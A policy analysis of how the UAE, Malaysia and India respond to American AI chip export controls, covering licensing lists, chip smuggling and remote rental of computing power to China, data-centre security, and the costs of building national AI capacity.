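In July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a group of favoured export destinations that includes close American allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the change to the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American interests, including in Operation Epic Fury, that year's American campaign against Iran.

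The upgrade allows only listed organisations to receive advanced chips without a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, including state-owned corporations and government contractors. An unlisted company can ask to be added, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide.

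G42 and Core42 have the least secure places on the list. Their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" by then or successfully reapply. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define the phrase. It could mean a new place of incorporation, a new headquarters or new owners. New owners would be awkward for a company that the UAE's national security adviser controls. Any of these changes would probably bring the UAE's national AI champion further under American law. The UAE might then keep its chips but lose some control over the company that holds them.

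### What the UAE controls for itself

Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish training frontier models, which is out of reach for nearly every state, from controlling inference, which smaller states can achieve. The UAE has made some progress towards controlling inference, as its government agencies can now buy chips without a licence or an expiry date and run open-weight models on them.

The American-run part of the campus gives the UAE much less control. Larry Ellison, chairman of Oracle, has said that Stargate UAE will be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the world's most advanced models. But those models belong to American companies, so another order like the one in June 2026 could cut an Emirati ministry off from a model running a few miles away.

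American officials will be able to inspect even G42's own clusters. The company is testing a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that uses cryptography to track every workload and shows them in real time who is using the chips. Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, calls it voluntary and "incredibly positive". The system should make diversion much harder to hide, and it is a stronger form of the panopticon effect than the Diffusion Rule's twice-yearly reports. An Emirati agency that wants to keep its work secret would do better to run its own machines.

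The UAE had its own AI researchers and models before the partnership. It founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in 2019, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi has published the Falcon series of open models since 2023. More computing power should help both institutions if they can get a share of it. However, the American companies that run the very large clusters will gain most of the experience of operating them.

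### Data centres in a war

After the war with Iran began in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the site to Reuters. It is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

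Emirati officials have been rethinking the campus since the first attacks. Four of Reuters' sources expect a network of data centres across the country instead of a single ten-square-mile site. The first gigawatt of capacity would stay where it is, with extra protection. Officials are considering underground halls, interceptors for drones and missiles, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 says work is going as planned.

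Dispersal limits the damage from any one strike, but it costs more and suits inference better than training, which works best when the chips are close together. It also does not remove the political reason for an attack. Iran attacked countries that hosted American forces, so the UAE would probably have been a target even without an AI deal, but a famous American data centre gives an enemy another target. The war also improved the UAE's standing in Washington, which cited Emirati support when it eased the chip rules.

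Customers in other countries share the risk. The Commerce Department promoted the campus as a base for serving the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 kilometres. A hospital in East Africa that rented computing power from the campus could lose service because of a war that did not involve its country.

### Saudi Arabia and the limits of exclusivity

Saudi Arabia made its own deal during the same Trump trip in May 2025, as part of a $600 billion economic package. SemiAnalysis reports that the Saudi developer DataVolt would invest $20 billion in American data centres. Humain, a new state-backed AI company, planned to install up to 500 megawatts of Nvidia systems over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. It also planned to install up to 500 megawatts of AMD systems. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain to buy the same number of chips as G42.

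In September 2026 Humain launched a platform built on a Chinese open-weight model. The company is not known to have lost any chip approvals as a result, though the launch is recent and Washington may still be deciding how to respond. Similarly, in the UAE, the Mohamed bin Zayed university built its reasoning model K2 Think on a model from China's Alibaba and released it with G42 in September 2025. G42 still got its licence two months later.

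Washington has a good reason to treat Chinese models more leniently than Chinese equipment. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them on Nvidia chips in Riyadh gives China no access to those chips. Huawei equipment in the same building might give China access, and so might renting the machines to a Chinese customer. So far, alignment appears to require breaking with China on hardware, investment and customers, while leaving some freedom in the choice of software. The State Department's objection to partners that support a "competing vision" could later extend to Chinese models.

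Washington has given the UAE a licence-free list but has not given Saudi Arabia one. The timing does not support reading this as a penalty for weaker loyalty, because the UAE received its list in July, two months before Humain's launch, and already had the defence status that Washington cited. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati arrangement to become the template for other Gulf states.

### The case for alignment, and the dependence it creates

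Chatham House uses the UAE as its example of alignment from a position of strength. An aligned state gets the best available technology quickly, without paying to develop it or to make products from competing suppliers work together. It may also get military protection. The UAE could not have built a rival to Nvidia in nineteen months at any price, and its current chip supply is far better than it could expect from Huawei.

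The drawback of this strategy is that it depends on one patron's plans. "Alignment is not a hedge," as Chatham House puts it, and a state that has given up the other great power's products and partnerships has little to fall back on if those plans change. American policy on chip exports to the UAE has changed several times since 2023, from case-by-case licences to a cap, then to a negotiated deal and a list of approved buyers. The New Lines Institute (2026), which favours the partnership, also complains of too little long-term certainty about chip supply.

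Most of the changes since May 2025 have favoured the UAE. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Emirati operators therefore have to turn away those customers or apply for a licence. The bureau adopted the July list without public comment and could shorten it in the same way. The investment framework runs until 2035, but Trump's term ends in January 2029.

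The UAE has some protection because Washington approves chips in stages and the UAE invests in stages, so each can slow down if the other does. Chatham House advises aligned states to also put in writing the conditions under which a partner may suspend access, and to keep enough technical staff at home to switch suppliers. It also advises them to bargain hard when they align, because that is when they have the most to offer. By the time the UAE aligned, G42 had already sold its Chinese holdings, but the UAE still had its capital to offer.

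### Could a poorer country do the same?

Few countries could match the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge. Spread evenly over ten years, it comes to $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's annual economic output, and it is conceivable only because Abu Dhabi's state funds have decades of oil wealth to invest. Energy is a limit even for the UAE. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current electricity demand.

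The UAE's political conditions are also unusual. One man oversees both national security and the leading AI company, which presumably made it easier for G42 to drop its Chinese partners within months. A government that has to persuade private firms, a parliament and a telecoms industry full of Huawei equipment would take longer. The UAE could also offer military cooperation in a war the United States was fighting.

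A poorer country can copy the UAE's security measures more easily than its investments. It can enforce export controls, admit American inspectors and let an American company build a data centre with chips that the company owns. That would bring faster services, some tax revenue and jobs. But without capital of its own, the country would have no share of the chips comparable to G42's fifth, and its ministries would be ordinary customers of a foreign cloud. This may still be enough for a small state that mainly wants cheap and reliable access to AI, provided it keeps an open-weight model on hardware it owns.

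## Malaysia: a transit country asked to police the chip trade

The UAE spent years bargaining for Nvidia's chips, but until November 2026 most companies in Malaysia could order them without a licence because the country was not on the 2023 licensing list. Data centres multiplied there, and American officials came to suspect that many of the chips were being used for China's benefit. Washington now expects the Malaysian government to help stop this and has threatened countries that tolerate it.

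### Data centres and chip packaging

Malaysia approved data-centre investments worth 1.25 billion ringgit in 2021, or 0.4 per cent of all approved investment. In the first half of 2026 it approved 95.8 billion ringgit (about $24 billion), or 43.9 per cent, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts the total since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. Land and power are scarce in Singapore, and much of the building is in Johor, the state next to it.

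People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. This is only an estimate, because Malaysian law does not require data centres to disclose their customers. Nvidia asks its cloud partners for some information about their customers, and limits Chinese customers to 49 per cent of a partner's business.

Malaysia also has a much older chip industry. Intel opened a factory in Penang in 1972, and the country now does about 13 per cent of the world's chip packaging and testing, the last steps before a chip is ready to use. This gives American companies a reason to want good relations with Malaysia. But the government has less leverage than one might expect from that share, because foreign companies own many of the plants, Taiwan packages nearly all the advanced AI chips, and a threat to disrupt packaging would mostly endanger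 Malaysian jobs.

### Shipping a chip and renting one

Chinese companies can benefit from chips in Malaysia in two ways. Smugglers can take the hardware to China, or Chinese customers can rent time over the internet on chips that stay in Malaysia. American law treated the two very differently until November 2026, though politicians often mention them together.

Since November 2023, exporters have needed an American licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies, even for an office in Kuala Lumpur. Quartz (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security restated this rule in May 2026, amid questions about whether Chinese AI companies had acquired high-end chips through their Malaysian operations. A Malaysian-owned company could buy chips without a licence, but American law required one to send them on to China.

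Renting chips was mostly legal because of the old opinions on cloud services that also cast doubt on the June 2026 order. Data centres could therefore serve customers who were barred from receiving the same chips (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Malaysian operator with a large Chinese customer might have been breaking neither country's law.

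Under the bureau's rule of 19 November 2026, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies from China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, counted across linked sites. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100s, which together draw roughly one megawatt. Computing power for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media, is exempt.

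Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face export restrictions. Their earlier remote-access arrangements may also carry legal risk. Morrison Foerster describes some of the bureau's statements about the legality of such arrangements as "contestable". The bureau's May guidance had let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using chips they already had until further notice, but it did not define "bona fide" (Holland & Knight, 2026).

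### How much reaches China

Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that have reached China through Malaysia. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 covers China as a whole, and its upper bound is more than five times its lower bound.

Court cases and seizures show that the trade through the region is real, but they reveal only the part that was caught. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over American servers that had gone on to Malaysia. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers.

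Malaysian customs officers have made two large seizures of AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport. In June 2026 they took 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October they took 30 more, worth 49.5 million ringgit, and AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports that they were closing in on a suspected smuggling syndicate. If each server held eight chips, a common number, the two seizures came to about 800 chips, or roughly one for every 800 in Epoch AI's estimate. Officials have refused to say where the October shipment was going, according to Popular AI's *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (2026), so that seizure is not public evidence of a Chinese buyer.

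The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore with a Malaysian subsidiary called Speedmatrix. McGuire, in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, cites New York Times reporting that Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and then bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Its main early customer was the Chinese company Alibaba. Renting chips to Alibaba would probably have been lawful at the time, but sending them to China without a licence would not.

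Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and called this unacceptable (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang conceded that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. But he said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed was among them, although Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). The US Justice Department is investigating. McGuire, who mainly wanted to learn how many chips had been diverted, complains that Huang's answers were evasive.

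Renting may be the larger of the two routes through Malaysia. If the industry's estimate is right, about 700 megawatts of data-centre capacity there serves Chinese customers. That could power about 500,000 H100s if it were used for nothing else, a little below Epoch AI's figure for all smuggled chips. The true number is certainly lower, because many data centres hold ordinary servers, but even a fifth of that 500,000 would be more than a hundred times the new threshold.

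### The permit rule of July 2025

In July 2025 the Trump administration was drafting a licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia and Thailand, as part of its promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule. TechNode Global reports that the draft included a grace period of a few months for companies from the United States and "a few dozen friendly nations", followed by narrower exemptions to protect supply chains.

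The same month, Malaysia began requiring a permit and at least 30 days' notice to the government from anyone sending American AI chips out of the country, including chips only passing through. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) attributes the rule to American pressure. But the government based it on Malaysia's own strategic goods law, so it could present the rule as routine regulation rather than obedience to Washington.

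Export Compliance Daily's *New Malaysian Controls Could Convince US to Loosen AI Chip Curbs* (2025) reports that a former official of the American bureau thought the permit rule might persuade Washington to exempt Malaysia from the coming controls. But when Washington issued a licence requirement sixteen months later, Malaysia was one of the five countries it covered. The permit rule may have helped delay the requirement, but the administration was slow to replace the Diffusion Rule for every country.

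### The October 2025 trade agreement

President Trump and Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. The United States would charge a 19 per cent tariff on most Malaysian goods and exempt about 1,700 product categories. Malaysia offered easier access to its market and accepted clauses on economic security.

The most disputed clause applies when the United States restricts imports from a third country for reasons of economic or national security and notifies Malaysia. Malaysia must then adopt a measure with "equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable for one. If Washington banned Chinese servers, for example, it could ask Malaysia to keep them out too. Another clause requires Malaysia to align with American export controls and stop its companies from selling what American companies may not. The United States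 could also end the agreement and bring back a higher tariff if Malaysia made a new trade deal with a country that endangered essential American interests.

The trade agreement went further than the permit rule, which covered only American chips leaving Malaysia. It would have tied Malaysian policy to future American decisions about goods from any country. The Malaysian government told critics it would act only on shared concerns and under its own laws. The text does refer to a shared concern, but a small exporting country would find it hard to tell the United States, one of its largest customers, that it does not share an American concern.

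China, Malaysia's largest trading partner, reacted within weeks. In November 2025 its commerce ministry expressed "grave concerns" about the agreement and urged Malaysia to consider its long-term interests. China is not known to have retaliated.

The agreement was to take effect 60 days after both governments confirmed they had completed their domestic procedures. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind Trump's tariffs did not authorise them, which removed most of what Malaysia was getting in return. In March the Malaysian trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, called the agreement null and void. Its legal status has been doubtful since, and Malaysia probably has no binding duty under it.

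### What Washington demanded in November 2026

Washington could put pressure on Malaysia without a treaty because American law applies to American chips even when they are abroad. Besides controlling rented computing power, the November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. Singapore was one of the first to sign the Pax Silica Declaration, so membership of the American coalition evidently did not exempt it from the licence requirement.

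Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter files reports. Microsoft can therefore fill a data centre in Johor with chips without a licence, while a Malaysian, Japanese or German company needs one. The security case for the exemption is that Washington can supervise its own companies more easily, but the exemption also gives those companies a considerable commercial advantage.

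The Bureau of Industry and Security will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The possible consequences it lists include restrictions on imports from those countries, tighter chip licensing, a lower status in the American export-control system and blacklisting of the companies involved. According to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. That is unusual for an export regulation and a sign of how far chip policy has become security policy.

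Malaysia's response changed within eight days. On 10 November Johari said that his government was not investigating Speedmatrix, because it had neither credible evidence nor a foreign request. Three days later his ministry denied that it had cleared the company and began checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported its chips. On 18 November, two days after Washington published the rule, Johari told data-centre operators to comply. The ministry planned to notify all 117 approved projects once it had formal word from the Americans, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

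On 1 December Anwar agreed to the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports. He cannot enforce this distinction for Nvidia's chips, since the United States decides who gets a licence, but he can refuse to turn away Chinese investors or to police them beyond what Malaysian law requires.

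### The problem of enforcement

Johari told parliament on the same day that his officials were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of who had the chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he asked Washington for the importers' names. The request is reasonable, since American exporters know their customers and will now have to report or seek licences for most large sales. Singapore's authorities similarly complain that they received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts when they investigated Megaspeed and other companies in 2025.

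But part of the problem is Malaysia's own doing. It requires no licence to import AI chips, so it never built a register of them. If it relies on American lists, Washington will know more than the Malaysian government about the computing power inside Malaysia. A simple requirement to register large imports would help Malaysian customs officers notice when chips disappear, and would give ministers their own figures to use when they dispute American claims.

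Technology may replace some inspections. Chatham House describes the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress that would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations. This would be cheaper for Malaysia than inspecting warehouses, but it would not reveal who was renting the chips, so data centres would still have to check their customers.

### The Cold War neutrals

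Small states have faced similar demands before. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which kept lists of goods that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Austria, Sweden and Switzerland were neutral and never joined, but they still wanted Western technology, and the United States worried that it would pass through them to Moscow.

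Switzerland reached an oral understanding with Washington in 1951 to limit its strategic exports to the East. It also issued certificates assuring American suppliers that Swiss buyers would not re-export their goods without permission. Austria and Sweden tightened their controls on re-exports in the 1980s. Austria amended its foreign trade law in 1984, under American pressure. Swedish customs seized parts of an advanced American computer system on its way to the Soviet Union in late 1983, and the government introduced new rules on re-exporting such goods in 1986.

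All three stayed outside COCOM and described the controls as national policy. Malaysia's permit rule follows the same pattern of a non-aligned country using its own law to protect its supply of foreign technology without joining the supplier's alliance. The Cold War cases suggest that a state can do this for decades and still be widely accepted as neutral.

The neutrals got a clearer bargain, though. Congress changed American export law in 1985 so that a country outside COCOM could receive the same licensing benefits as a member if its controls were comparable. Malaysia introduced a permit rule but later appeared on a list of risky destinations. The neutrals also followed lists that COCOM's members had to agree on unanimously, which made sudden changes difficult. Washington can change its chip policy alone, and Chatham House complains that the policy's inconsistency makes planning deeply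 uncertain for America's partners.

Malaysia also has closer trade ties to China than the neutrals had to the Soviet bloc, which bought a fairly small share of their exports. China is Malaysia's largest trading partner and may use half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity. A customs officer in 1983 could find a forbidden computer by opening a crate, but renting computing power sends no goods across the border, so Malaysia would have to supervise what companies do on machines that are lawfully in the country.

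### What compliance costs and what it buys

The costs appeared before the November rule. Bankers told Teoh that lenders had stopped about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres and expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power, whose data-centre arm is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value, or 5.5 billion ringgit, within a few days as investors guessed how much of its business came from Megaspeed. One investment banker said that no lender would deal with a company under American investigation, so an operator can lose access to loans without having broken any law.

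Malaysia's largest long-term loss would be its Chinese customers. Some can stay, because the exemption for recommender systems covers much of what Chinese internet companies do, and Washington may license others. American companies may take over some of the space. Malaysia would then still earn rent and sell electricity, but its own companies would own fewer of the chips. It has few alternatives, because Huawei makes too few chips to fill the gap and Washington warned against using them in its guidance of May 2025. That month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project built on Huawei's chips, and her office withdrew the announcement within days.

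In return, Malaysia gets protection from American import restrictions or blacklisting, which could damage its electronics industry. That industry is older than the data centres and employs far more people, so checking customers and inspecting cargo is a small burden by comparison. Compliance has not brought Malaysia the preferential treatment that the UAE received for its money and its break with China, and the US is not known to have offered it.

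Malaysia could at least ask for terms like those the neutrals had in 1985, with published conditions for leaving the list. The bureau is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. On 6 December Anwar called the situation worrying but under control for now and said ministers would assess the impact, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026).

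## India: building national AI capacity while avoiding a bloc

The Cold War neutrals kept their supply of Western computers by policing re-exports. India, also non-aligned, responded to American controls by building its own supercomputers. It now wants national AI capacity, but most of the chips it is using are American.

### The Cray that India could not buy freely

In the 1980s the American company Cray Research dominated the market for supercomputers. India wanted one to forecast the monsoon, but the same machine could help design missiles and nuclear weapons, and India had set off a nuclear explosion in 1974. In November 1987 K. Natwar Singh, a junior foreign minister, told parliament that Washington would release the Cray XMP-14 but not the higher-capacity XMP-24. He added that the two models had identical processors and that the smaller one met India's needs (Rajya Sabha, *Written Answers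 to Questions*, 1987).

The weather centre in New Delhi received its Cray supercomputer on strict conditions. The machine stayed under American security until 1994, according to India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray*. Geospatial World describes an American-appointed gatekeeper who monitored who came in and what they processed. These conditions effectively ruled out the Cray for India's space agency, whose own mainframe needed 12 to 18 hours to process one radar image taken from an aircraft.

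A second sale failed altogether. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but the American government spent two years debating how to prevent its use in weapons work, and India withdrew in December 1992. Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, reports that the machine was still at Cray's factory in Wisconsin, where engineers used it only to test spare parts.

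By then India had spent another $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the PARAM, at a new state laboratory, the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC). The work took three years. The PARAM linked up to 256 small processors that worked on parts of a problem at the same time. The 1993 version had 28 times the peak speed of the Cray that India had agreed to buy, and a PARAM cost about $350,000. The speed comparison overstates the PARAM's advantage, because a parallel machine reaches its peak speed only on problems that split neatly into many parts.

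### What the PARAM achieved

The PARAM gave India a computer that it could use for any purpose, including nuclear research, without foreign approval. It may also have made American refusals seem less useful. In 1994 IBM installed a supercomputer at the same Bangalore institute under an American licence, and by June 1997 the company had quadrupled the machine's speed, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America*. But the Cold War had ended and fast computers were becoming common, so Washington might have relaxed its export controls anyway.

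Americans disagreed about whether the controls had worked. Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project, which opposed nuclear proliferation, felt vindicated because India had been forced to build its own machine. Lisa Kjaer of Cray complained that Washington had created a competitor. Milhollin had the better case on capability, since the PARAM was far weaker than the best Crays. Kjaer was right about the Indian market, but C-DAC had sold only about 30 machines by the mid-1990s, a handful of them abroad.

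India still depended on foreign processors. C-DAC could buy the PARAM's chips abroad because American export controls concentrated on complete supercomputers. Today's controls cover AI chips themselves, so if Washington blocked their sale, India could repeat the method only with much weaker chips.

When new Cray supercomputers went on sale in India in the mid-1990s, *Fray over Cray*, an article in Down To Earth magazine, quoted a warning that Indians would neglect their own development and then be refused the latest models again. C-DAC was already losing engineers to Silicon Graphics, Cray's new partner. India continued its programme, but in November 2025 its fastest ranked supercomputer, at C-DAC in Pune, was 188th in the world and ran on Nvidia chips.

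### The IndiaAI Mission

India's main AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees, a little over $1 billion. It subsidises computing power, models, datasets and start-ups. Private companies such as Jio Platforms and Tata Communications supply the chips, and the government pays part of the hourly price for approved users. The scheme offers more than 38,000 chips, according to Digital India, a government website. The government's press office, PIB, said in February 2026 that users pay 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar.

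This pool is large for researchers but small for a frontier developer. The 2025 Diffusion Rule would have capped India at about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the scheme has not reached even that number. The American developer SpaceXAI has about 550,000 newer chips in its Colossus 2 cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a 100,000-chip cluster costs three to five billion dollars, so the Mission's whole budget would buy between a fifth and a third of one.

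The money also seems to be arriving slowly. According to the personal website veda.ng, the Mission had received about 4 billion rupees by early 2026, under 4 per cent of its budget.

Indian users have not taken up all the computing power on offer. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government had approved about 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects. The full pool could supply that in ten days, though the total may exclude larger allocations to companies training national models. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) quotes an official who admits that uptake is too low. The government therefore wants to let suppliers rent chips to customers anywhere in the world. It also plans to add 10,000 chips and pay in advance for five years of their use.

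Indian founders nonetheless complain that chips are hard to get. Both accounts could be true. A growing company may need thousands of the newest chips in one place, while the subsidised chips are spread across six cities and more than a dozen suppliers.

Renting much of the surplus to Chinese companies would also bring Indian data centres under the American licence rule of November 2026.

### Dependence on American suppliers

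The largest private projects rely on Nvidia even more than the Mission does. Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026) lists a one-gigawatt Reliance data centre for which Nvidia agreed to supply chips, and a joint venture between Nvidia and the engineering group Larsen & Toubro. Yotta, an Indian cloud company, plans to spend over $2 billion on more than 20,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia will also be a major customer of Yotta, running its own cloud service inside that cluster under a four-year deal worth over $1 billion.

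American cloud companies are building data centres in India too. Google announced in October 2025 that it would invest about $15 billion in an AI hub in the south-eastern city of Visakhapatnam, and two months later Microsoft promised to invest $17.5 billion in India. These data centres will bring computing power closer to Indian users but leave it under American ownership.

India's programme fits a pattern described in the Sovereign AI Index (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The index concludes that countries that build national data centres to avoid relying on American cloud services mostly end up relying on another layer of American technology. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects it tracked worldwide had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

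### Indian models and Chinese ones

The Mission has selected 20 proposals for home-grown models, twelve large and eight small. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) mentions a speech model from Gnani.AI, multilingual models from BharatGen, and two models from the Bangalore start-up Sarvam with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that Sarvam trained its models from scratch in India. The government launched another family of Indian models, Chariot-1, on 26 November 2026, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

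None of these models is at the frontier. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 27 times as many as Sarvam's largest. Parameter counts are a crude measure of ability, but the Sovereign AI Index also found that the fifty top-ranked models all came from the United States or China.

Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports that Indian models sometimes beat leading frontier models on regional benchmarks, especially in understanding documents. This is plausible, since American developers have less reason to work on scanned forms in Tamil or Marathi. But these results don't show that an Indian model could replace a frontier model in programming or cyber defence.

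In November 2026 Sarvam began selling access to open-weight Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Its Token Factory service runs them on computers in India, alongside Sarvam's own models. The company already processes more than 450 billion tokens a day on one DeepSeek model, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). Critics objected that a company built with state support for Indian AI was promoting Chinese products. That same week, its co-founder Vivek Raghavan had warned against relying on foreign models in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026).

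The founders answered that private investors had paid for the chips and that selling tokens would help fund Indian models. They also argued that customers' data would stay in India. The government accepted the separation between state-funded research and commercial services, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026).

Sarvam's position is more consistent than it looks if the concern is who runs a model and sees the data. Neither the Chinese government nor DeepSeek can switch off a copy of the weights in Bangalore, but India would still depend on Chinese developers for the next version. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* (Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan) blames government policy more than the company, arguing that India has backed a few champions without building the wider industry they need.

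Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that the Indian government may ask sensitive sectors such as defence and aerospace to avoid foreign companies' frontier models. That would reduce the risk of foreign surveillance or a sudden loss of access, but Indian engineers would have to use weaker tools in fields where rivals may be using the best ones.

### Sovereign AI layer by layer

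India's control over AI differs at each layer. The cost estimates for the first four layers below come from Woodward and Rogoyski, who offer them only as orders of magnitude.

| Layer | What a state needs to control it | Rough cost | Who can manage it | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Laws on who may use data, and power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal work | Almost any state | Shared platform with 7,541 datasets |
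| Applications | People who can test, adapt and operate AI | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Most states | Large software industry |
| Inference | Domestic computers running open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions | Many states, some by sharing | Indian companies, mostly with Nvidia chips |
| Fine-tuning | Further training of an existing model on local material | Under ten million per model | Many states | Within easy reach |
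| Frontier training | Huge clusters and experienced researchers | Hundreds of millions per model, rising to billions | The United States and China | Trains smaller models |
| Advanced chips | Chip designers, factories and chipmaking tools | Tens of billions | No state entirely alone | Imports them |

For most countries, inference is the best place to spend money. Domestic inference capacity protects ministries and hospitals if a foreign supplier withdraws a hosted model, and it lets them keep their data in the country. Analysts cited by Woodward and Rogoyski think most of the economic value of AI and nearly all the legal exposure lie in inference, although most of the announced money is for training.

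Models with free weights still need expensive hardware to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. At the prices Woodward and Rogoyski give for large clusters, an installation of that size would cost two to three million dollars, which a small state could afford for its most important offices. Serving a whole population would take many more installations.

Few countries should attempt frontier training. Woodward and Rogoyski report that even Britain is concentrating on inference, testing, skilled people and a national open-weight model rather than trying to match the frontier.

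### The cost of keeping up and the cost of following

Woodward and Rogoyski cite Epoch AI's estimates that the cost of training a frontier model has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016 and 3.5 a year since 2020. If the cost doubles each year, a budget that pays for one frontier training run today will pay for an eighth of one in three years. If it grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, the same budget will pay for about a forty-third. A country that wants to keep training at the frontier must therefore increase its budget at the same rate as the leaders.

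Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the cost of reaching any given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a government that pays $1 million for a certain quality of translation today would pay about $77,000 next year and $455 in three years.

Both trends can hold because the best model keeps changing while a given score stays fixed. The first trend also covers the cost of training a model, whereas the second mainly covers the cost of using one. The two are connected, because leading developers' research yields better methods and the chips they pay for get cheaper. When developers publish their weights, followers avoid the cost of training altogether.

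It also gets cheaper to train a model of fixed ability, though more slowly. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the computing power required about every eight months. Ignoring cheaper chips, the time a follower needs to match a given frontier model is roughly:

delay = 8 months × log₂(cost of the frontier model ÷ follower's budget)

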